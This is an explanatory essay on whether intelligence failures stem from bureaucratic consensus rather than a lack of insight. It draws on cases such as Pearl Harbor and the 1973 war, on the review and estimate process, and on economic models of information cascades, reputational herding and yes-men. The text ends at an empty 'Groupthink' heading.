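# Do intelligence agencies fail because of bureaucratic consensus rather than lack of insight?

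## What does it mean to blame an intelligence failure on consensus?

Bureaucratic consensus is a common explanation for serious intelligence failures. Its proponents, including former analysts and scholars of organisations, argue that someone inside the agency has often read the evidence correctly, but that this reading never reaches the officials who need it. They argue that this happens because other offices must agree to the text of a report, analysts who go along with their colleagues have easier careers than those who hold out, and an error everybody shared brings little blame on anybody. If they are right, large agencies lack candour more than insight, and hiring cleverer analysts or buying better satellites will not help much.

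Derek Grossman made a mild form of this complaint in RAND's *Giving Intelligence Analysts Their Voices Back* (2016). He wrote that American agencies teach their analysts to "speak truth to power", but that the phrase may sound empty to people who have watched coordination and review water down their work. Coordination requires other offices and agencies to agree to a draft, or record their disagreement, before an agency issues it. Grossman did not think political pressure was the main problem. He wrote that universities encourage scholars to draw different conclusions from the same evidence, whereas intelligence reviewers press for a single agreed view.

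### What analysts write, and when it fails

Analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) start from raw reports, including accounts from human agents, satellite images, intercepted communications and open material such as foreign newspapers. FPRI's *It's a Cultural Thing* (2005), an article on the agency's culture, describes their job as distilling this mass of information. The result is finished intelligence, a written assessment that an agency issues to officials. The CIA also runs spies, but the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 11* described integrated analysis as the agency's first duty.

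Finished intelligence consists mostly of judgement. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied two famous failures for the US government, took as a motto a remark by Michael Hayden, then head of the National Security Agency: "If it were a fact, it wouldn't be intelligence." Jervis distinguished two meanings of failure. An estimate may not match what later information reveals, or it may fall short of what people can expect from good intelligence, given the information available.

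An intelligence failure here means a serious mismatch between what agencies told officials and what turned out to be true, with harmful consequences. It can be a miss or a false alarm. A miss is a failure to warn of a real threat, as when the CIA told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger on 6 October 1973 that war between Israel and its neighbours was unlikely, hours after he had learned that it had begun. A false alarm is a warning of a threat that was not real, as when US agencies judged in 2002 that Iraq had active programmes to build weapons of mass destruction.

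Blaming consensus is an accusation about process, so it falls under Jervis's second meaning of intelligence failure. A mismatch between the estimate and the facts cannot prove it alone, because a careful analyst with thin or doctored evidence can reach the most reasonable conclusion and still be wrong. Jervis complained that inquiries tend to infer flawed procedures from a wrong answer.

### Signals, noise and dots

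Much of the vocabulary for arguing about intelligence misses comes from the historian Roberta Wohlstetter. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), she examined why the United States was so unprepared when Japan attacked its fleet in Hawaii in December 1941, even though it could read top-secret Japanese codes and had many warnings of danger. To explain this, she distinguished signals, the pieces of information that point to what an adversary will do, from noise, the much larger mass of irrelevant, contradictory or misleading information around them.

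The noise in 1941 was considerable. Army and Navy intelligence expected a Japanese attack and had named 7 December as a possible date, but they thought it would hit Guam, the Philippines, or British and Dutch possessions in Asia. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts that other reports pointed to Siberia or the Panama Canal. Earlier warnings that came to nothing had lowered the Americans' guard, and their planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* cautions its readers by quoting Wohlstetter's remark that it is "much easier after the event to sort the relevant from the ...".

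Her finding is narrower than many people who cite it think. Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026) point out in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures* that by "available" she meant the signals existed somewhere in the communication system. She did not mean that anybody had recognised them. A decoded message in a file is a signal, but the consensus explanation requires an insight, which means an analyst must have understood the message and said so.

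After 2001 a second phrase, "connect the dots", became popular. Shelby (2002), the senior Republican on the Senate's intelligence committee, blamed the agencies for failing to do this in his report *September 11 and the Imperative of Reform in the U.S. Intelligence Community*. The dots are facts that mean little separately but would add up to a warning if someone put them together. The 9/11 Commission (2004) explained why nobody did: "No one component holds all the relevant information." The image is poor in at least one respect. In a colouring book, as Schneier observed in *Intelligence Analysis and the Connect-the-Dots Metaphor*, the dots are already on the page with numbers beside them, but an analyst has neither the numbers nor any assurance that a given mark is a dot.

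The two diagnoses also call for opposite remedies. More sharing and a stronger centre are the remedy when separate offices each held a fragment of the information, but they may make things worse when too many offices had to agree. Gladwell's *Connecting the Dots* (2003) traces the swings in American opinion on the question. Pearl Harbor looked like a failure of scattered and quarrelling services, which was part of the reason for creating the CIA in 1947. The psychologist Irving Janis later put the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 down to groupthink, his term for the suppression of doubt in a close-knit group that values unanimity. Rivalry between agencies came to look healthy until the attacks of 2001 changed minds again, and Shelby's report of December 2002 blamed the agencies for competing. A case in which offices failed to share information is therefore no evidence for the consensus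 explanation, even though both kinds of failure involve a bureaucracy that did not act on a clue.

### Five explanations

Almost any failure invites five explanations, and consensus is only one of them.

Blaming an intelligence failure on consensus means claiming that an analyst read the evidence correctly and the organisation blocked that reading. Failures can have other causes. The agency may never have collected the information, because it had no agent in the right place or the adversary hid its plans well. Analysts may have had enough information but misread it, typically by fitting each new report into a picture they already held. Leaders may have received the warning and ignored it. A former US defence intelligence officer argues in The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* that this happens repeatedly, including in the months before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.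 Finally, the event may have been impossible to foresee. Moscow decided to invade Afghanistan only in December 1979, the month its troops went in, so a firm prediction that summer would have been a guess.

The CIA veteran Jack Davis, who taught a course on intelligence successes and failures, drew up a similar scorecard in an essay reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016). Davis asked whether sound methods would have produced the right judgement. If so, he blamed the analysts when they regularly used such methods but had not done so in this case, the managers when competing bureaucratic priorities had kept the methods out of regular use, and the leaders when politics had. If no available method would have worked, his verdict was "blame history". The list is useful partly because it allows for failures that are nobody's fault.

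Several causes can operate in one case, and they can be hard to separate. *Constructing Cassandra*, a book by Philippe Silberzahn and Milo Jones, traces the CIA's surprises to its identity and culture. Silberzahn (2023), in *How do strategic surprises happen?*, summarizes the argument: "What surprises us depends on who we are." This resembles the consensus explanation, but if an agency's culture determines what its analysts notice in the first place, there may be no correct reading inside the agency for anyone to suppress, and the agency lacks insight after all. A reviewer in the CIA's own journal, in a piece also titled *Constructing Cassandra* (2017), thought the book showed little understanding of how intelligence works.

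### Four tests

As a single sentence the consensus explanation is too loose to check. It contains four statements, and a case has to satisfy all of them before consensus deserves the blame:

1. Before the event, somebody inside the agencies had read the evidence correctly (the insight test).
2. Something on the way up stopped that reading or diluted it (the blockage test).
3. The cause was a wish for agreement or a fear of blame (the motive test).
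4. A different organisation would have let the reading through without a flood of false alarms (the remedy test).

The test for whether consensus blocked a warning relies mostly on documents. Early drafts, comments from other offices and the footnotes where agencies record dissent can show what changed between an analyst's first draft and the finished text. If the warning arrived unchanged, the fault lies higher up the chain.

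Motive is harder to establish, because a majority can reject a correct reading for honest reasons. Davis gave an example from 1973. The chairman of the committee responsible for warning across the US agencies grew worried about a war in the Middle East. In two successive weeks he was ready to issue a warning, but each time he consulted the CIA's regional experts and accepted their judgement that war was unlikely. He later explained that he covered the whole world and had only recently begun reading about the region in detail, while they had followed it for years. His correct worry did not reach the leadership, but by his own account he was not trying to avoid a dispute or protect himself. He deferred to people who knew more, which is usually sensible.

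The remedy test exists because any agency can avoid misses by warning of everything. Lowering the warning threshold, the strength of evidence at which an analyst or agency decides to issue a warning, reduces misses but increases false alarms. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats Pearl Harbor as this kind of problem, in which an analyst must alert the leader now or wait for better evidence, and either choice can prove disastrous. Israel faced the same difficulty in 1973. Egypt mobilised its army nineteen times between January and October of that year without going to war, according to Gladwell, and responding each time would have been ruinous for a small country with a citizen army. It might also have provoked the war it was meant to guard against.

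The problem is worse when real threats are rare, because even an excellent screener can end up with mostly useless leads. Gladwell reports that the FBI's counterterrorism division had 68,000 unassigned leads, of which he guessed a few hundred were useful. Suppose 300 were useful, and a screener keeps 90% of those and wrongly keeps only 5% of the rest. The screener ends up with 270 useful leads and 3,385 useless ones, a ratio of more than twelve useless leads to one useful one. To pass the remedy test, an organisation has to distinguish real threats from false ones better than this, or make false alarms less burdensome. Simply letting more leads through would miss fewer threats but raise more false alarms.

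### Why one person who was right proves little

Accounts of intelligence failures tend to dwell on the insight test because an ignored analyst makes a good story, but it is the easiest of the four tests to pass. Wirtz writes in *The key to intelligence success* that scholars generally agree that accurate information, or even a formal warning, exists somewhere in the system before a surprise. If so, passing the test does little to distinguish one failure from another.

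Some dissenters are right by chance. If fifty analysts follow one country, and each has an independent one-in-twenty chance of believing that a coup will come this year, the probability that at least one believes it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, whether or not a coup is coming. Real analysts talk to each other, and a lone analyst who turns out to be right often had good reasons. Still, an inquiry looking for someone who was right in an organisation of thousands will probably find one. Officials had imagined a suicide hijacking before 2001, for instance, but a warning about it would have had to stand out among tens of thousands of others.

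After an event, people tend to remember their forecasts as better than they were. Before President Nixon's visit to China in 1972, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to estimate the probability of various outcomes, such as a meeting with Mao. When he later asked them to recall their estimates, they remembered having been more confident about the things that had happened than they were. A memorandum written before an event is therefore much better evidence of insight than an interview after it.

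Kern and colleagues tried to measure how much even memoranda can mislead. They studied tens of thousands of US diplomatic cables from 1973 to 1979 about Iran and Afghanistan. Many people count the 1979 upheavals in both countries as American intelligence failures. The researchers used a language model to convert each cable into 1,024 numbers, so that cables with similar meanings lay close together. They used cables that resembled no group of others in a 90-day window as a proxy for signals. Their proxy for dots was months in which the average content of the cables, or its spread, shifted abruptly.

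Odd cables were no more common before the crises than in the quiet years, and slightly more common in the first half of the period. Abrupt shifts became more frequent as the crises approached, but they were not exceptionally large compared with earlier ones. The method is crude because it detects unusual content without measuring its importance, and one cable that stood out was about the trade in dried apricots. It also covers only one stream of reporting and leaves out secret intelligence. The cables that the researchers read themselves are perhaps more persuasive. In 1974 and 1975, American diplomats reported that the Afghan government was unstable and that Soviet influence over its army was growing. Anyone who had raised the alarm then would look prophetic now, but the government lasted until 1978.

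Inquiries seldom examine anything but failures. Jervis pointed out that nobody can test a cause this way, because the same factor may be just as common in successes. For consensus, the missing cases are those in which colleagues rightly talked an analyst out of a warning. Such warnings leave a few deleted paragraphs in a classified file, and no commission has a reason to count them.

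## How does one analyst's judgement become the official view?

Analysts write for an agency, and several other people review a judgement before it goes out under the agency's name. Each has a sensible reason to be involved, but each can also cut something, so a warning can drop out of a draft without anyone trying to suppress it.

### From a question to a finished paper

Work often starts with a question from an official. In *Analytic Culture in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a study by the anthropologist Rob Johnston that the CIA published in 2005, one analyst describes what happens next. The analyst first reads up on the analytic line, the agency's established position on the subject, and checks earlier publications and the data. Then the analyst looks for links between the question and what the agencies have already issued. Once an answer takes shape, the analyst discusses it with the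 immediate group until they reach "some consensus on its meaning". Only then does the analyst write it up, pass it around the office and send it out for review.

The draft comes late in this sequence. If a colleague talks the analyst out of an unusual reading during the group's conversation, no early draft will contain it. An investigator looking for a blocked warning would normally compare drafts, and so would miss it.

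Analysts have good reasons to start from the existing line. A new analyst inherits years of other people's work, and an official who reads on Monday that a regime is stable and on Thursday that it is about to fall will want to know what changed. But the line also discourages disagreement. Roger George, a veteran analyst whom Jones quotes, wrote that arguing against it can look like undermining teamwork, or even like self-promotion.

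Managers review the draft next. The first principle in Martin Petersen's guide to the review process is that finished intelligence is "a corporate product, not a personal one". Much of what reviewers ask for is ordinary good writing. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, lists the qualities that the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main analytic agency, treats as critical in a paper. The main conclusion must be clear and come at the top, the reader must be able to see why it matters, and the argument must be logical. These rules suit a reader who has only four minutes, but they also push the writer towards a single conclusion. A doubt that belonged beside that conclusion may be moved to the second page or left out.

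The draft then goes to other offices and, on many subjects, to other agencies for coordination. Some of their objections correct facts. Others concern emphasis, or a sentence that might contradict something the objecting office published last month. This step is hard to judge because adding reviewers makes it more likely that someone will catch a mistake, but also more likely that someone will object to a correct draft. If five offices separately review a draft containing a mistake, and each has a 30% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If the draft is instead right but unwelcome, and each office has a 10% chance of objecting to its main point, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With eighteen reviewers, that chance rises to about 85%.

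The numbers are invented, and real reviewers influence each other, but adding reviewers still makes it more likely both that someone will catch an error and that someone will resist a correct but awkward judgement. An office that can hold up the text until the sentence changes will often get that judgement removed. If the office can only record its disagreement, the judgement stays in with a note attached.

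Finally the agency issues the paper. Its readers usually do not learn who wrote it, and they cannot easily tell whether a cautious sentence reflects an analyst's uncertainty or changes made over several rounds of comments.

### Estimates and dissents

The National Intelligence Estimate, the US agencies' formal joint judgement on a major question, takes the same process further. It dates from 1950, when the CIA set up an Office of National Estimates after North Korea's invasion of the South surprised Washington. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, directed the office from 1952 to 1967. According to *Beacon and Warning*, an essay on Kent's career, representatives of the armed services, the State Department and other agencies chose the subjects. Kent's office, with a research staff of 25 to 30, wrote the drafts. All the participating agencies then reviewed them, and the finished text was meant to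 represent a consensus.

Kent tried to keep that consensus honest. Twenty or thirty analysts might sit in one room and argue over a draft paragraph by paragraph. One of his rules let anyone present comment on any part of the paper, so an Air Force representative could criticize the section on economics. When the participants could not settle a disagreement, Kent let them record it in the text, and the agencies still do this.

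Agreement did not give the estimates much authority. Officials who shared an estimate's conclusions learned little from it, and those who disagreed could attack its methods or its writers.

Today the National Intelligence Council does this work. Its National Intelligence Officers are senior specialists, each responsible for a region or subject. Griffin's *Estimating the estimators* describes their job as boiling down a bewildering array of agency views and sources. An officer agrees on the questions with the agencies and has someone write a draft. Agency representatives then go through it line by line, and the heads of the agencies meet to approve the result. The main conclusions appear at the front as key judgements, which may be all a busy official reads.

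An agency that cannot accept a judgement may print a dissent, as several did in the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons. Only agencies can do this, so an analyst who disagrees with another agency may get a footnote if their own agency agrees, but one who disagrees with their own managers has no such outlet. Readers of an estimate can therefore see where agencies disagreed with each other, but can learn little about how much disagreement each agency had already settled internally.

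Ron Marks, a 16-year CIA veteran, thought that much was lost in these meetings. He told *Government Executive* for "Beautiful Minds", its 2003 article on unconventional analysts, that participants take sides over whether a piece of intelligence belongs in the text, and that the search for unanimity then removes the truly controversial analysis. Marks put part of the blame on leaders, who become exasperated when the agencies cannot give them a clear, unanimous report, so agency heads try to speak with one voice.

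The Council is much weaker in 2026 than it was two years ago. It sits within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which Congress created in 2004 to coordinate the agencies after the September 11 attacks and the errors over Iraq. In 2025 the director, Tulsi Gabbard, moved the Council to ODNI's headquarters and dismissed its acting chair. By the summer of 2026 about twenty of its staff had left or lost their posts, including the senior officers who oversaw analysis on Russia, China and Europe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). ODNI as a whole had shrunk from about 2,000 people to little more than 1,000.

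Jay Clayton, who became director in August 2026, wants to restore the office's traditional functions, including coordination, according to officials cited in Palmer's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (2026). By November he was asking some former staff to come back, Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026) reported. A smaller Council is probably not an improvement, even if consensus causes some failures, because National Intelligence Officers also run the meetings where a minority can argue its case, and someone has to make sure that the losing side's objection is included in the written assessment.

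### Words that everyone can sign

When agencies disagree about how likely something is, the easiest way to settle the matter is to find a phrase they can all accept. They can then sign the same sentence and believe they agree, even if they read it very differently. Kent once asked his colleagues to write down the odds they attached to "serious possibility", and their answers ranged from 80–20 in favour to 80–20 against.

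Suppose one agency puts the chance of an invasion at 30% and another at 70%. Both can accept the wording that an invasion "is a serious possibility", but an official who reads it does not learn that the agencies disagreed, or which has the better evidence. Averaging the two figures to 50% would also hide the disagreement, which is useful to know about because one agency may have a source that the other has never seen.

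Kent wanted estimators to give odds, such as two to one or five to one. When a colleague complained that this would make the CIA sound like a bookie's shop, Kent replied, "I'd rather be a bookie than a goddamn poet." Opponents of numerical odds held out for decades. One of their main objections was that numbers give a false impression of precision, but *Beacon and Warning* cites later research that found this fear unfounded.

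Vague wording also protects its writers, and it makes a forecast easier to agree on because it commits them to little. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which produces the government's joint assessments, reviewed 36 of its papers on communist intentions. It admitted it had sometimes drafted "somewhat equivocally and so allowed ourselves a fairly wide margin of error". According to Riehle's account of the review, some judgements were so hedged that it was hard to tell whether they had been right.

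American analysts now work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, a written standard that grew out of the 2004 reform. It calls for objectivity, independence from political considerations, timeliness and the use of all available sources. Its nine rules of craft require analysts, among other things, to describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumption and consider alternative explanations. The directive also gives the agencies a common vocabulary of probability. Curlee and Feinberg (2026), in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, a critical history of ODNI, call the improvement modest. They write that readers can now compare two agencies' papers more easily when their conclusions differ, but that the directive's ideas are not drastically different from those Kent published in 1949.

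An ODNI group checks compliance by grading a random sample of papers every year. Two graders separately score each paper from 0 to 3 on each rule, then discuss their scores until they agree, and a third grader reviews the result. The graders normally leave out one of the nine rules, that judgements should be accurate, because accuracy is so hard to determine. Riehle cites critics who worry that tired graders will look for superficial signs of compliance, and that grades vary widely unless the graders have trained together. A paper can score well for explaining its uncertainty, but the scores do not usually show whether coordination moved the judgement closer to the truth or further from it.

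### How old agreements become new evidence

*Curing Analytic Pathologies* (Cooper, 2005), a study published by the CIA's own research centre, describes a common practice called layering, in which analysts use earlier coordinated papers as the starting point for new ones. This saves a great deal of work, but an error can remain after the people who made it have left, and analysts can become more confident in a judgement without any new information.

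Suppose an analyst thinks a country is as likely as not to have a secret weapons programme, so the odds are 1 to 1. A report then arrives that would be four times as likely if the programme existed as if it did not. The analyst multiplies the odds by four, using Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability. The odds are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, and the agencies agree to publish that the programme is likely.

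A year later a colleague starts from the published 80%, finds the same report in the file and counts it as new evidence, which raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. If a third analyst repeats the mistake, the odds reach 64 to 1, or more than 98%, although there is still only one report. None of these analysts is obviously careless. Each has respected the agreed position and then looked at the evidence, much as Johnston's analyst described.

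Coordination makes the mistake harder to undo. Once eighteen agencies have endorsed a judgement, an analyst who wants to reopen it has to do so with all of them. Directive 203 offers some protection, because it requires analysts to distinguish underlying intelligence from assumptions and to explain why a judgement has changed or stayed the same. Following those rules properly would mean asking what the 80% was based on, but an analyst who is short of time can instead accurately describe the judgement as consistent with previous reporting.

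Analysts could fall into layering because they have many papers to read and trust the people who wrote them, even if they don't want agreement or fear blame. Layering can therefore help a consensus persist, but it is only weak evidence for why the consensus formed.

### Milo Jones's "drive for consensus"

In his thesis, Jones makes the fullest argument that seeking agreement is part of the CIA's character. He identified four traits that he thought had persisted in the agency's culture from 1947 to 2001: its staff were too alike, they put too much faith in a narrow idea of scientific reason, they preferred secrets to openly available information, and they had "a relentless drive for consensus". He argued that together these traits allowed the agency to be surprised by the Cuban missile crisis, the Iranian revolution, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the attacks of September 11.

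Jones considered Janis's groupthink a "hot" process, driven by the emotions of a small group. His idea of consensus also included a colder process, in which the agency filters information until the result neither contradicts its earlier positions nor dismays other agencies and its readers. He thought that recruitment and training helped to produce this habit, and that analysts also anticipated what officials and other agencies would accept. Cooper also traced the failures to ingrained practices within the agencies, and doubted that the reorganisation of 2004 would cure them. If Jones and Cooper are right, reorganising the agencies will not achieve much.

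Jones relies mostly on what people said about the CIA. He found it "inescapable" that the agency had a highly consensus-driven culture, based on Johnston's interview with an analyst and Cooper's remark on layering. That conclusion is too strong. The interview shows that the analyst consulted the existing line and talked to colleagues, but a careful doctor or newspaper editor might describe a working day in much the same way. The account also doesn't show that anyone had a correct judgement that could have been lost.

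A speech by Robert Gates is better evidence, because Gates ran the agency. In March 1992, shortly after his confirmation as director, he told CIA analysts that they produced "a corporate product". They must take others' views into account during coordination, he said, and "discard the academic mindset that says their work is their own". His reason was respectable. Their papers counted in Washington because they represented the considered view of the whole analytic directorate.

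Gates also said that the agency needed "voices crying in the wilderness", and invited dissenting analysts to send him their views. But they had to go through their office directors, the people they were most likely to disagree with. He told them not to use the channel for trivial disputes, and saw no excuse for taking complaints to outsiders. Jones, citing the former CIA analyst John Gentry, reports that many listeners took the speech as an attempt to muzzle them. The rules about dissent are on record, but how far they discouraged anyone is harder to know, since Gentry was himself a critic of CIA management.

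Jones's most specific example comes from 1984, when the head of the CIA's Soviet economy division argued forcefully that Moscow would soon face a hard choice between military and civilian spending in its next five-year plan. Other agencies, especially the Defense Department, would not consider the idea, so it never appeared in the CIA's assessments. Jones interprets this as the CIA deferring to an objection it expected from the Pentagon.

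This story fits the consensus explanation, since a well-placed official had the right insight and it disappeared for a bureaucratic reason, but it rests on one email. A retired CIA officer who wished to remain anonymous sent it to Jones in 2007, 23 years after the event. Without the draft, it is hard to say how good the argument was or whether anyone had an honest reason to reject it. The economics behind it may have looked weak at the time, and predicting a painful budget was some way short of predicting that the country would cease to exist. The CIA also did not ignore the subject in general. Riehle reports that its analysts maintain they had accurately described the weakening of the Soviet economy before 1991.

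A larger problem with the thesis is its design. Jones chose four surprises and found the same traits before each, but by his own account the traits were there all the time. Traits that were present for 54 years cannot by themselves explain why the agency was surprised in 1979 and not in some other year. Jones might answer that the traits made surprise possible and that the timing depended on events. That is reasonable, but it makes his claim weaker and harder to test.

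The same habits did not prevent some very blunt forecasts. In October 1990 the National Intelligence Council's estimate *Yugoslavia Transformed* predicted that the federation would collapse within a year and that serious ethnic violence would follow. It added that the United States and its allies could do little to keep the country together. Croatia and Slovenia declared independence the following June. The estimate was clear, early and right, although it was a coordinated product of the kind that critics call the lowest common denominator. It changed very little in Washington, where officials were preoccupied with the Soviet Union and two of the most senior thought they already understood Yugoslavia.

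## Why would a sensible analyst go along with the majority?

Coordination lets other offices object to an unusual judgement, but it does not force an analyst to give in. Economists and psychologists have proposed four main reasons why people often agree anyway. They may think their colleagues are probably right, fear being wrong alone, want to match a superior's opinion, or belong to a group so close-knit that nobody voices a doubt. The first two are forms of herding, which means following the judgement of others instead of one's own evidence.

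Any of these can produce a unanimous report, but not all of them meet the motive test.

### Information cascades

Suppose fifteen analysts predict in turn whether a country will go to war this year. Beforehand, war and peace look equally likely. Each analyst has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They hear the earlier verdicts but cannot see the evidence behind them. They want only to be right and have no career worries.

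Ann speaks first and has only her own evidence, so she reports what it points to. Suppose that is war. Bob can work out from her verdict what she saw. If his evidence also points to war, he says war. If it points to peace, the two pieces cancel out, and we assume he goes with his own in a tie. If Ann and Bob both say war, Carol, who speaks next, knows of two pieces of evidence for war, and her own can cancel only one of them. Even if hers points to peace, the odds of war are 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7, which is 7 to 3, or a 70% chance. She therefore says war whatever her evidence is. Dan learns nothing from Carol's verdict, because she would have said the same thing either way. He is in the same position as she was, so he and the other eleven also say war whatever their evidence is.

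Economists call this an information cascade. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published the model in 1992, and *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research that followed. If Ann and Bob disagree, their verdicts cancel out and Carol has only her own evidence to go on, as Ann did. A cascade begins as soon as one side leads by two verdicts. In this example, the chance that a cascade has started is 58% after two analysts and 93% after six.

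The group ends up wrong if the two analysts who start the cascade were both wrong, which has a probability of 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. If the fifteen had written down their verdicts independently and taken a majority vote, they would have been wrong about 5% of the time. The analysts have the same evidence in both cases, but in the cascade most of them never reveal theirs.

The 16% depends on what Bob does in a tie. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that he tosses a coin, so his agreement with Ann means less. By their formula, the cascade is then wrong about 25% of the time, not much better than the 30% for an analyst working alone. They also show that if Bob is slightly overconfident and always backs his own evidence in a tie, everyone after him makes better decisions. Agencies may therefore benefit from a few analysts who trust their own evidence a little more than they should.

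An official who hears ten of these analysts agree and treats their views as independent would put the odds of war at about 4,800 to 1. The real odds are a little over 5 to 1, because only Ann and Bob contributed evidence.

People do behave roughly like this. In an experiment by Anderson and Holt, subjects each drew a ball from an urn in private, then announced in turn which of two urns they thought it came from. Cascades formed in 41 of 56 rounds. Bikhchandani and colleagues also cite research on transplant waiting lists, where patients turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so.

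The model's most important assumption is that people can see each other's conclusions but not each other's evidence. When they can see that too, the pool of shared evidence keeps growing and a large group almost certainly settles on the right answer. Analysts in one office can usually read the same reports, so a cascade among them is less likely. A cascade is more plausible between agencies that guard their sources, because one may know that another believes a secret weapons programme exists without knowing why.

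Cascades also depend on analysts giving a verdict without a probability. If Ann could say "70%" and Bob "84%", everybody could work out what each of them had seen, and no cascade would start. This is a good argument for the numerical odds that Kent wanted. Adding a vague middle option can make things worse. Suppose the analysts may say "war", "peace" or "even chance", and the penalty for an error grows with the square of its size. Ann, at 70%, is closer to an even chance than to certainty, so she says "even chance" whichever way her evidence points. Bob learns nothing from her answer and does the same. All fifteen analysts end up saying "even chance", and none of them passes on any evidence.

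The even starting odds are a more serious problem, since wars are rare. Suppose the chance of war is 10% beforehand. Ann's evidence for war raises it only to about 21%, so she says peace, and so does everybody after her. If four analysts all had evidence for war, pooling it would put the chance at about 77%, but an official would hear four verdicts of peace. The agency would miss the war even though nobody had given in to anyone and each verdict was reasonable given what the analyst knew.

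The order of speaking matters too. If Ann speaks first and her evidence is even slightly better than everyone else's, Bob defers to her immediately, and the group becomes only as accurate as Ann. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, and US Navy courts use a similar order. The committee chairman who kept deferring to the CIA's regional experts in 1973 was in something like Bob's position.

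Cascades are fragile, however. The true odds are only about 5 to 1, so a single new report that everybody can see may end a cascade. If the report points to peace, the next analyst whose own evidence also points to peace is back in a tie and will predict peace. The model can therefore explain how a mistaken view takes hold, but it explains much less convincingly why an agency keeps that view through years of contrary reports.

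### Being wrong alone

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) gives a less innocent reason for copying. In its model, managers care about their reputations, and under some conditions they ignore valuable information of their own and imitate one another. The model is about company investment, but the idea applies easily to analysts.

Suppose half of all analysts are able and half are not, and nobody knows which are which, including the analysts themselves. Able analysts all read the evidence the same way, and they are right 80% of the time. The rest guess at random. Ann gives her verdict, then Bob gives his, and later their manager learns what really happened. If the manager takes both verdicts at face value, Bob's reputation comes out like this:

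| Outcome | Chance that Bob is able, in the manager's view |
|---|---|
| Ann and Bob both right | 65% |
| Only Bob right | 53% |
| Ann and Bob both wrong | 46% |
| Only Bob wrong | 13% |

A mistake does little harm to an analyst's reputation if a colleague makes it too, because misleading evidence would lead two able analysts to the same mistake, whereas a lone mistake looks like a bad guess. Even being right helps an analyst's reputation less when the analyst is alone than when a colleague agrees.

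Suppose Ann has said war and Bob's evidence points to peace. Her report and his evidence cancel out, so war and peace are equally likely. If Bob agrees with Ann, he can expect a reputation of about 56%. If he reports what he saw, he can expect 33%. Reporting what he saw would be better for his reputation only if he were at least about 88% sure that Ann was wrong. A shrewder manager would realise that Bob was copying and learn nothing from his agreement, which would leave his reputation at 50%. That is still better than 33%, so Bob would copy Ann anyway.

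Scharfstein and Stein thought that this kind of herding required able people to make the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that such herding usually doesn't require this. If able people are more often right, anyone who wants to look able should back the outcome that seems more likely, and a colleague's verdict affects which one does. An official may badly want to know about a 30% risk of invasion because being unprepared would be disastrous, but an analyst whose reputation depends on being right will predict no invasion and be right 70% of the time.

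The incentives in a public agency seem to fit this model fairly well. McKee (2008), in *The Organizational Design of Intelligence Failures*, observes that a bad outcome may get an official demoted or dismissed, while a good one usually brings only a small reward, often after a long delay. According to a commentary in the magazine Reason, an analyst who dissents from an accurate consensus is much more likely to attract notice than one who shares the majority's mistake. Blame from outside the agency can increase the pressure to conform.

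The model may not fit intelligence work well, however, because it depends on a manager who finds out the truth and remembers who said what. In intelligence, the truth may take years to emerge, or never emerge. Some people also have reason to stand out. An analyst already out of favour has little reputation left to lose, and an ambitious one may gamble on an unusual forecast because ten colleagues with the same view cannot all get the same promotion.

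### Yes-men

An analyst can also follow a superior against the opinion of every colleague. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) derived this behaviour from the way supervisors judge work that nobody can measure directly. One way is to compare the worker's report with the supervisor's own impression. This encourages the worker to investigate properly, because a careful report is more likely to match, but it also encourages the worker to guess what the supervisor thinks.

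Suppose an analyst's evidence is right 70% of the time, and so is the supervisor's private opinion. If the analyst has no idea what that opinion is, an honest report will match it 58% of the time and a false one 42% of the time, so an analyst who wants to agree with the supervisor is more likely to succeed by reporting honestly. But a rumour about the supervisor's opinion that is more than 58% reliable predicts that opinion better than the evidence does. If the rumour is right 90% of the time and the evidence contradicts it, an analyst who reports the rumour instead has about an 87% chance of agreeing with the supervisor. When they do agree, the supervisor takes the report as confirmation, even though it only repeats the supervisor's own opinion.

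Analysts can have reason to conform even when their boss is neither vain nor tyrannical. In Prendergast's model, supervisors need good information and would be better off if their staff knew less about their views. But analysts in an intelligence agency can easily learn those views, because the analytic line is in print and the managers who review new drafts may well have approved it.

Prendergast concluded that a firm might do better not to reward performance at all, accepting less effort in return for more honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz disagreed, showing in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can get a worker both to work hard and to tell the truth. That may be right in theory, but it is hard to see an agency using one. McKee points out that a superior in a public bureau cannot freely pay for good work or dismiss people for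 bad work, so rewards tend to be future promotions and postings. An analyst who hopes for a good posting in three years has to keep the superior's goodwill until then.

Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argued that yes-men are mainly a problem in government, because a company full of them loses money and tends to go bankrupt. This is too simple, since companies can also make bad decisions for years before they run out of money. But agencies do get less feedback than most firms, and get it later.

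### Groupthink

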